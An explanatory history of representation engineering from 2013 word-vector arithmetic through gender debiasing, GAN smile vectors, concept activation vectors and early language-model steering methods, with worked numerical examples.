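# Representation engineering: origins and development, 2013 to 2026

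## What representation engineering is, and the ideas it rests on

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for finding how a neural network represents a concept in its internal numbers, and using this to monitor the network or change what it does. Most of the work is on large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field, though many of its methods are older.

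In a typical case, a researcher who wants to know how a model represents honesty asks it each of a few dozen questions twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. While the model runs, the researcher records its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Subtracting the average list for the lying runs from the average for the honest runs gives a single list of numbers, which serves as a "direction" for honesty. The researcher can then score the activations from a new conversation against that direction to see whether they look more like the honest runs or the lying ones. The researcher can also add the direction to the activations while the model is writing to see whether its answers become more honest.

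Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 examples were usually enough for the procedure. Scoring or adding a direction does not require retraining the model.

### From text to activations

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which begin by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running total at the token's position. The totals then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020), each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, so the total at "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each part takes the running total as input, computes a new list of the same length and adds it to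 the total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running total of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a researcher who records the stream halfway through the model gets everything that earlier layers have added and not yet cancelled. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) compares this to inspecting a program's intermediate memory.

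Training fixes a model's weights, but the model computes new activations for every input, with a separate list at each layer and token position. Researchers who extract a direction therefore have to choose a layer and a position. They commonly compute one direction per layer, often at the last token of the prompt, and keep whichever works best in a test.

### Why a direction and not a neuron

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but the arithmetic is the same. "Activation space" is the space that contains these higher-dimensional arrows, and a direction is a way an arrow can point.

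A direction in the residual stream can represent a concept such as honesty even if no single neuron does. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which combines the numbers in the stream into one number, its activation. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains, the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Suppose one neuron has the fixed vector (1, 0) and an activation of 0.6, while another has the vector (0, 1) and an activation of 0.8. Together they add (0.6, 0.8) to the stream, a vector that points along neither neuron's own. Each layer has thousands of neurons whose vectors can combine in this way.

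There is also no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it accordingly, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation for how it does this is the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises: networks store concepts as overlapping directions that are not quite at right angles. On a sheet of paper only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, but in a space of several thousand dimensions an enormous number can be nearly perpendicular. Because the directions still overlap a little, each concept interferes slightly with others.

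Researchers debate how hard single neurons are to interpret more in late 2026 than they did in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that researchers train separate networks to extract. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So even if every neuron turns out to be interpretable, their contributions still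 have to be added up, and a direction in the residual stream does that.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method for finding a direction is the difference of means. If activations had only two numbers each, two honest runs might give (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two lying runs (0, 2) and (2, 0). The honest average is then (4, 5) and the lying average is (1, 1). Subtracting the lying average from the honest one gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way, v = (0.6, 0.8).

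Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the run was honest, and use its learned weights as the direction. Zou and colleagues mostly subtracted activations in pairs and took the axis along which the differences varied most.

All of these methods find whatever separates the two sets of inputs, whether or not it is the concept the researcher had in mind. If the honest prompts happen to be longer than the lying ones, the direction will partly encode length. Researchers therefore prefer contrast pairs, two inputs that are identical except for the concept. Other small differences can still remain. When the inputs are multiple-choice questions with answers A and B, Wehner and colleagues advise shuffling the order of the answers, since otherwise the direction may encode the letter.

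### Three operations

Given a direction v of length 1 and an activation h, almost everything in the field comes down to three operations. The first is the dot product h · v: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. It measures how far h extends along v. The second adds a multiple of v to h, and v is then a steering vector. The third subtracts from h exactly the part that lies along v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) as above and a new activation h = (2, 1):

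| Operation | Formula | Working | Score along v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | h · v | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 | 2.0 (h does not change) |
| Add, with strength 3 | h + 3v | (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 |
| Remove | h − (h · v)v | (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The new activation's score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The earlier honest runs averaged 6.4 and the lying runs 1.4, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 3.9. The new activation is below it, on the lying side. Adding 3v moves the activation to the honest side, but only an experiment can show whether the model's text then becomes more honest.

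Adding 3v, where 3 is the chosen strength, shifts every activation by the same amount whatever the input. In this example, it also increases the activation's length from about 2.2 to about 5.1. Activations much longer than those a model normally produces can degrade its text, so some methods scale the result back to a normal length. Removing the component along v changes each activation by an amount that depends on the input, and leaves an activation with no such component unchanged.

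The example also shows the leakage that superposition causes. Suppose a second concept, politeness, lies along (1, 0), which overlaps with the honesty direction. Adding honesty then also raises h's politeness score from 2 to 3.8, and removing honesty lowers it from 2 to 0.8.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These operations depend on the assumption that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1976 psychology paper about how people picture quantities along an imaginary number line, and its popularity in machine learning to a 2022 paper on superposition from the AI company Anthropic. The survey counts 16 papers that had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025.

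Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, split the idea into two parts in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is composition as addition: a network represents the presence of a concept by adding that concept's vector, so a passage of informal feedback gets the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. The second is intensity as scaling: the stronger the concept, or the likelier its presence, the longer the vector. A passage that is probably but not certainly about Monday gets a shorter Monday vector. Put together, an activation is a weighted sum,

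h = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

where the d's are concept directions, the x's say how strongly each concept is present, and b is a constant offset.

Steering relies on both parts, since it assumes that adding a vector adds a concept and that adding more of the vector gives more of the concept. Scoring also requires that a dot product can recover x₁ from the sum without too much interference from the other terms. Olah considered making this a third condition but left the question open.

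The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Researchers contest the hypothesis, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) advises people who work on safety not to build on it.

### Reading and control

Zou and colleagues divided the field into reading, which locates a concept in the activations and can monitor it, and control, which changes the activations to change behaviour. Scoring is a reading operation, and adding and removing are control operations. A bad monitor misses lies or raises false alarms but leaves the model's text unchanged, while a bad intervention damages the text or has unintended effects.

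Zou and colleagues warned that a direction useful for detecting a concept may not be useful for controlling it. Suppose a model's activations shift in a certain way whenever a conversation turns to crime, and that lies are more common in those conversations. The shift will detect lies fairly well, but adding it to the model's activations may just make the model talk more about crime.

For this reason they graded evidence by the kind of experiment that produced it. Predicting the concept from the activation, even on unfamiliar data, shows only a correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the direction and seeing the behaviour change shows that the direction affects it. Removing the direction and measuring what the model can no longer do tests whether the direction is necessary. Removing the whole concept and then restoring only the direction tests whether it is sufficient. They trusted reading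 methods more if those methods also allowed control.

There is also a mathematical reason for the gap, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out in general in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose the activations in the worked example are written in different units, so that the first number is always twice as large. The activation (2, 1) becomes (4, 1). A vector added to activations has to change in the same way, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8). A vector used for scoring has to change in the opposite way, to (0.3, 0.8), to keep the score at 2.0. The steering and scoring vectors now point in different directions, though the model has not changed. They are different kinds of object, and they coincide only if one assumes a particular way of measuring lengths and angles in activation space.

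In practice, a vector that steers a model well does not always detect well. When Shone and Dunlap used the output vectors of single neurons in place of trained directions, the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

One can also control a model by changing its weights, so that it produces the desired activations without intervention at run time. Wehner and colleagues note that the two methods can be equivalent, since adding a fixed vector to an MLP's output is the same as changing the constant that the MLP always adds.

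### The main steps, 2013 to 2026

- 2013: Mikolov and colleagues find that simple arithmetic on word vectors captures relations such as male to female.
- From 2015: Radford and colleagues, and then others, edit the output of image generators by moving along directions in the generators' internal space.
- 2022: Subramani and colleagues compute vectors that make a language model produce a chosen sentence. Burns and colleagues search a model's activations for a representation of truth without using labels.
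- March to August 2023: Turner and colleagues steer a model with the difference between its activations on two prompts. Li and colleagues shift selected attention heads to make answers more truthful.
- October 2023: Zou and colleagues bring reading and control together under the name representation engineering.
- Late 2023 to 2026: the work divides into steering, reading and training-time methods.

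## 2013 to 2019: directions with meaning in word embeddings and image generators

Before transformers, researchers used word embeddings as standalone tables that give each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Unlike a transformer, which computes new vectors for each input, such a table gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Much of the arithmetic behind representation engineering began with these tables.

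### The offset method

The numbers in the table come from a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described the two training methods behind the software word2vec. In Skip-gram, a small model uses each word's vector to predict the words within ten places of it. In the continuous bag-of-words method, the model averages the vectors of the four words on each side of a gap to predict the missing word. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the predictions, and words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The training text has no labels for the words or the relationships between them.

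Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) noticed that the difference between two such vectors can capture the relation between the words. If the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", one can reach "queen" by starting at "king" and taking the man-to-woman step:

x = king − man + woman

The result almost never lands exactly on a word, so the method picks the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as x. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

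cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With invented vectors of two numbers each, king = (8, 2), man = (2, 3) and woman = (1, 3) give x = (7, 2). A vocabulary of five words then ranks like this:

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity with x |
|---|---|---|
| king | (8, 2) | 0.999 |
| queen | (9, 4) | 0.990 |
| man | (2, 3) | 0.762 |
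| woman | (1, 3) | 0.565 |
| bread | (1, 6) | 0.429 |

The top word is "king", which is already in the question. The method therefore excludes the question's three words and takes the highest-ranked remaining word, "queen".

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions covering 14 relations, from capitals and currencies to plurals and past tenses. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a random guess from a vocabulary of a million words would almost never be right. The best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6%. On the separate grammar test that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had introduced, the type of vectors those three had used scored 35%, and the newer ones scored up to 61%.

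Mikolov, Chen and colleagues also found that representing a relation by the average difference across ten word pairs, instead of the difference from a single pair, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The difference from any one pair reflects unrelated meanings of its words ("king" is also a chess piece and a surname), and averaging partly cancels these out. Later work on activations averages over many prompts for the same reason.

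### The excluded words

Discarding the question words can make the arithmetic look better than it is, although a person solving the puzzle would not answer "king" either. In the table above, the step from man to woman is (−1, 0) and the step from king to queen is (1, 2). The angle between these steps is more than 90 degrees, so the five words contain no consistent male-to-female step. The method still produces "queen" because man and woman are so close together that x stays close to "king", whose nearest neighbour is "queen". Taking the step backwards would also produce "queen".

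Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the offset method with the question words allowed as answers. In questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", the method adds the offset (woman − man) to the starting word (king). The word nearest the result was the starting word in 93% of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. On plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset was right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals may therefore mean only that singular and plural forms, such as "banana" and "bananas", are close together in the embedding.

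Linzen also found that accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when he reversed the questions and asked for the city instead of the state. If the relation were one fixed step, it should work equally well in both directions. Many cities share one state, so the steps from Chicago to Illinois and from Sacramento to California are unlikely to be the same.

In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) ran the full word2vec analogy test on the standard Google News embedding with the question words allowed as answers. Accuracy dropped from 74% to 21%.

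These results weaken but don't refute the claim that each relation is a fixed step in the space. In Linzen's own experiments the offset method always beat the shortcuts, with an overall lead of 33 to 42 percentage points over the nearest-neighbour shortcut, depending on the embedding. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured two parts of the claim separately. The first is that the steps from words of one class to words of another, say from any country to any capital, point in similar directions. The second is that the steps between correctly matched pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing, are more regular than those between mismatched pairs. They concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

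Representation engineering mostly needs the first half. A direction for honesty has to point in general from runs where the model lies towards runs where it is honest, but it does not have to map a particular lie to the corresponding true statement.

*Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) makes an even weaker assumption, that a flat boundary can separate the source words from the target words. It does not require the steps to be parallel, and it still finds regularities. Such a boundary is enough for scoring, since the side a word falls on identifies its class. The result is less encouraging for adding, which applies the same step to every word.

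### The gender direction

Word vectors also reflect the prejudices in their training text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to find the part of an embedding that represents gender and remove it from words that should not carry it. They used the Google News embedding, which has 300 numbers per word, and scaled every vector to length 1.

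They began with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she and he, woman and man, mother and father, and Mary and John. A single pair would have been unreliable because a word like "man" can also mean people in general, or be a verb, as in "man the station".

They then combined the pairs with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the direction the pairs share. Suppose two pairs gave the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), which both point mostly along the first axis. Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA picks out the second axis, along which the pairs disagree.

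The algorithm avoids this by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both of its words. Each pair then contributes half its difference twice, with opposite signs. In the example, the points become (2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5), which spread most along the first axis, as they should. One passage of the 2016 paper describes PCA on the plain differences, but the formal algorithm and the released code both use the midpoints. The developers of Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, noted the mismatch in a comment.

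One axis accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs of gendered words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction, g. Ten random vectors had no such dominant axis.

A word's dot product with a gender direction measures how female or male the word is in the embedding. With the simple she-minus-he difference as the direction, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end of a list of occupations, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The scores agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was (rank correlation 0.51). A second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm, ranked the occupations similarly (0.81).

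To remove gender from a word, they subtracted its vector's component along g and scaled the result back to length 1. They did this only for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", so that words like "queen" and "mother" kept their gender component. To identify the gendered words, they compiled a list of 218 from dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend it, which gave 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both.

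Before the edit, a majority of crowd workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the top 150 she-he analogies that the embedding generated. After the edit, the share fell to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

The analogies are the weakest part of this evidence. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the edited one "physician". Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the usual code excludes words in the question, so it could not have returned "doctor". When they allowed those words, the unedited embedding returned "doctor". The analogy in the title of the 2016 paper has the same problem: with the question words allowed, the embedding completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues still held that embeddings contain real bias, and the occupation scores,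 which involve no analogies, support that view.

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues applied nearly the same method as Bolukbasi and colleagues to language models, using prompts instead of words and activations instead of a fixed embedding table. They took differences between paired inputs, ran PCA on them with both signs included, and used the top axis for scoring and removal. Bolukbasi and colleagues could decide word by word where removal was appropriate, but there is no such list for a language model's activations, where the same token may need its gender in one sentence and not in the next.

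### What removal leaves behind

The edit sets a word's score along g to exactly zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether the edit also removed the gender information.

They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm, given the edited vectors without labels, sorted them into two groups that matched the original male-female split with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original gender association of 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

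K-means clustering splits the space with a flat boundary, so its result shows that another direction, at right angles to g, still separated most of the male-stereotyped words from the female-stereotyped ones. The classifier's result alone could not show this, because the classifier was non-linear and might have used leftover information in a form that directions cannot capture.

This happened because the edit left most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The stereotype was spread over many correlated dimensions, and the edit removed one of 300. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

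Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of the problem. In their embedding, "receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the words nearest the "softball" end of the line between "softball" and "football". But their estimate covered only the similarity lost by removing the gender direction, so it missed any gender information stored elsewhere.

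Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in an embedding whose developers had tried to confine gender to a single coordinate during training, so that users could drop that coordinate. In the same tests, the classifier still recovered the association for 96.5% of the words, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary embedding trained on the same text.

Removing a direction from a neural network guarantees a score of zero on that direction, because the edit and the score use the same vector. The score is therefore little evidence that the network has lost the concept. Testing whether the concept is gone requires searching for it with a different method or checking whether the network still behaves as if it had the information.

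### Arithmetic on pictures

A word embedding is a table of vectors, so one can only edit it and inspect the result. An image generator produces images from its vectors, and Radford, Metz and Chintala tried the same arithmetic on those vectors.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, similar latent vectors usually produce similar images.

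Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained networks to generate images of bedrooms and faces from latent vectors of 100 numbers. They repeated the king-and-queen calculation on the vectors behind generated faces. The results were unstable with one face per concept, but averaging the vectors of three faces per concept consistently produced the expected image. A similar procedure turned faces from one side to the other. The paper gives sample images as evidence but no measured success rate.

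In the same paper, Radford and colleagues drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activations of a hidden layer near the end of the generator, whether a given spot was part of a window. They then switched off all 200 of the layer's feature maps (channels) that had positive weights in the classifier. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. Switching off channels is cruder than subtracting a direction, but it follows the same logic of using a probe to locate a concept in the activations and intervening there to change the output.

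A plain GAN only turns vectors into pictures, so a researcher cannot look up the vector for an existing photograph. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, added an encoder, a network that maps a photograph to a latent vector. They trained on CelebA, 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" and "pale skin", but did not use the labels in training.

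After training, Larsen and colleagues used the labels to compute a vector for each attribute, subtracting the mean latent vector of faces without the attribute from the mean of faces with it. Adding the fringe vector to a face gave the person a fringe that matched the colour and texture of their hair. The method did not always change one attribute alone. They noted that being a man went together with having a moustache, and warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy make-up and lipstick.

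### The smile vector

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, reported a problem with an online service that added or removed smiles in people's photographs. The service used a smile vector, the difference of means between smiling and unsmiling faces. When it removed a smile, it also made the face look more masculine.

The cause was in the photographs. By the counts in White's table, about 40% of the men in CelebA smile, against about 53% of the women:

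| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

Men therefore make up 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling faces and 25/52, or 48%, of the unsmiling ones. Suppose that each face's vector is a sum of parts, with s added if the person smiles and m added if the person is a man. The average smiling vector then contains s + 0.35m and the average unsmiling vector contains 0.48m, and subtracting gives

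smile vector = s − 0.13m

Adding this vector adds a smile and removes about an eighth of the difference between women and men. Subtracting it does the reverse, as White's users saw.

White corrected for this by balancing the data before averaging, repeating examples from the smaller groups until men made up the same share of smiling and unsmiling faces. Both averages then contain the same amount of m, so subtracting one from the other leaves s. White did the same with smiling and having an open mouth, which are physically linked. In the data, 75% of the smiling faces have open mouths, against 23% of the others. Balancing them gave two vectors that White could apply separately, for example to produce a closed-mouth smile.

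Balancing works only for attributes that have labels. White also built a vector for sharpening images from CelebA's "blurry" label, but it brightened them as well. The people who labelled the photographs were apparently more likely to call dark ones blurry, and there was no brightness label to balance. So White took a large set of photographs, blurred copies of them with software, encoded both sets and subtracted the averages. Because each original differed from its copy only in blur, the resulting vector sharpened images without the unrelated changes.

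These are contrast pairs of images. When such pairs can't be made, researchers can balance the examples instead. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) does so for this reason, balancing smiling and being male across the examples before fitting directions for other facial attributes.

White also used the same vectors to classify faces. A face was classified as smiling if its dot product with the smile vector exceeded a cut-off. Over all 40 attributes, classifiers built this way averaged 86% accuracy with one generative model and 84% with another, compared with 87% for a network trained specifically to recognise the attributes.

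The averages overstate how well the method works, because a classifier can score well on a rare attribute such as baldness by nearly always answering no. Smiling is a fairer test, since almost half the faces smile. On smiling, the first model's vector scored 87% and the second's only 68%, compared with about 52% for always answering no. Yet White used the second model to show faces moving smoothly from a frown to a grin along the smile vector. That vector visibly controlled smiling but was mediocre at detecting it, an early example of the gap between reading an attribute and controlling it.

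White also recommended moving between two random input vectors along an arc instead of a straight line. Nearly all vectors drawn from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution have a length close to 10, but the midpoint between two of them has a length of only about 7. Vectors that short almost never occur in training, and the generator produces weak images from them. Moving along an arc keeps the length roughly constant. People who steer language models face a similar problem when a steering vector makes an activation unusually long.

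### Directions inside a classifier

A generator takes latent vectors as input. Most networks have no such convenient input space, so any concepts they use have to be found in the layers between input and output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for concepts in these layers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, citing word vectors and image generators as precedents. They worked mainly with image classifiers and asked whether a concept that a person cares about, such as stripes, influences a classifier's decision that a picture shows a zebra.

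The user supplies the concept as a set of examples, in some experiments as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues recorded the network's activations at a chosen layer for these examples and for a set of random pictures, then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weight vector, which points towards the examples, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. "Stripes" did not have to be one of the categories the network had learned to recognise, and the network did not need retraining.

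Finding the vector shows that the layer contains information about stripes, but the network might make no use of it. To test this, Kim and colleagues calculated how the network's score for "zebra" would respond to a tiny push along the vector. If f(x) is the activation for picture x, h the function that turns this activation into the zebra score, and v the CAV with length 1, the sensitivity is

S(x) = lim (h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))) / ε, as ε goes to 0

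If a push of 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.002, the sensitivity S(x) is about 0.2. This is a directional derivative, so one can compute it from the gradient without making the push. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a push toward stripes raises the zebra score for 80 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept with a small but consistent influence can score as high as one with a large influence.

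Any two sets of pictures, even two random sets, will give a vector, and a meaningless vector can still get a high score by chance. This problem affects every method in this section. To guard against it, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had nothing to do with the category.

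In two widely used image classifiers, the method showed, as expected, that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The vectors also reflected associations in the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three showed women in neckties.

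Unlike the smile vector, which is a direction in a network's input, this direction lies inside the network, and the method also tests whether the network uses it. The test only measures the effect of an infinitely small push, and a network can respond quite differently to a large one. The output was also a single number, the score for a category.

By 2019, researchers had found meaningful directions in word embeddings, in the input space of image generators and in the hidden layers of classifiers. They had also met several difficulties that would come up again, including averages that picked up unrelated attributes and concepts that were still detectable after attempts to remove them. None of these experiments had pushed a language model's hidden activations along a direction while it generated text, so it was not yet known whether this would meaningfully change what the model wrote or just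 produce nonsense.

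## 2019 to 2022: steering vectors and the search for what a language model knows

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, shifted a language model's activations towards a chosen topic or sentiment as it generated text, which mostly stayed readable. They used a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, and did not change its weights.

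### Pushing activations while the model writes

The method pairs GPT-2 with a small scorer that estimates how well a text fits the wanted attribute. For topics such as science or religion, the scorer is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token. For sentiment, the scorer is a one-layer classifier that Dathathri and colleagues trained on labelled film reviews.

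They applied the push to the model's keys and values, two vectors that each attention part computes and stores for every earlier token. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and the value carries the information they receive from it. Earlier text can influence the next token only through these vectors, so changing them changes how the model continues the text.

To write one token, the method runs GPT-2, computes the score, and works backwards through the network to find the small change to the stored keys and values that would raise the score fastest. It makes that change, repeats the process three to ten times, then samples the token and starts again for the next one. Kim and colleagues had calculated how a classifier would respond to a tiny change inside the network, whereas this method actually makes the changes and accumulates them.

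If the method only raised the score, it would soon produce text that satisfies the scorer and reads as nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. One is a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities far from those of the unmodified model. The other mixes the modified probability p′ with the original probability p, giving each token a weight of

p′^γ × p^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95

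With γ = 0.8, a word with probability 0.4 under the pushed model and 0.0001 under the original model gets a weight of about 0.08.

Human annotators then judged whether passages matched the intended topic or sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. The comparison included a cheap alternative, which draws several passages and keeps the one the scorer likes best:

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
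|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Pushed activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Pushed activations, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, the push accounted for nearly all of the effect. It also brought in words that weren't on the list. One passage pushed towards science used "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws". For sentiment, pushing alone was no better than picking the best of several ordinary samples, and it made the text considerably less fluent. Combining the two worked much better than either alone.

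The same method, run in reverse with a classifier for toxic text, cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output. On prompts that just named an ethnic or religious group, the toxic share fell for two of the three groups and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each token needs several extra forward and backward passes through the network, and the shift computed for one token is of no use for the next. The procedure produces no direction for "science" that a researcher could store, inspect or add to another text.

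### A vector for each sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for fixed vectors. They first tested whether adding one vector to a frozen model's activations could make it write a particular sentence word for word.

They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector z, added it to the activations at a chosen place in the network, and measured the probability the model gave the sentence. Gradient descent adjusted z for up to 500 steps to raise that probability, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Finally, they gave the model z and a start-of-text marker, and had it generate text.

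They tried this on 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They measured success with BLEU-4, which scores the overlap between two texts in runs of up to four words, with 100 for a perfect match. Adding the vector after the attention part of layer 6 scored 100 when they added it at every token and 99.8 when they added it only at the first. The score fell to 34 when they added it at the embedding, before any layer had run, and to 7 when they added it just before the final conversion to word probabilities. Later steering work has also mostly intervened in the middle layers.

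A vector that reproduces a sentence may simply be storing it. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 768 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes, more than the 896 or so that Subramani and colleagues estimated for the text of a 128-word sentence. They tested this possibility by trying to recover sentences with their words shuffled and strings of random tokens. Both were harder to recover than real sentences, so the vectors do rely on what the model has learned about English. Most of the space around them still does not correspond to meaningful text. Of 24 new vectors drawn at random to match the average and spread of 4,000 learned ones, only 5 produced full sentences.

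The experiment closest to later steering concerned sentiment. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, and found a vector for each. They subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple λ of the difference to the vector of a new sentence:

z_new = z + λ (mean of target vectors − mean of source vectors)

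This applies the arithmetic of White's smile vector to sentences. With λ at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged. At 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Larger values of λ often produced repetition. On the full test set, the method did about as well as a 2017 system built for changing sentiment, but methods borrowed from machine translation did much better.

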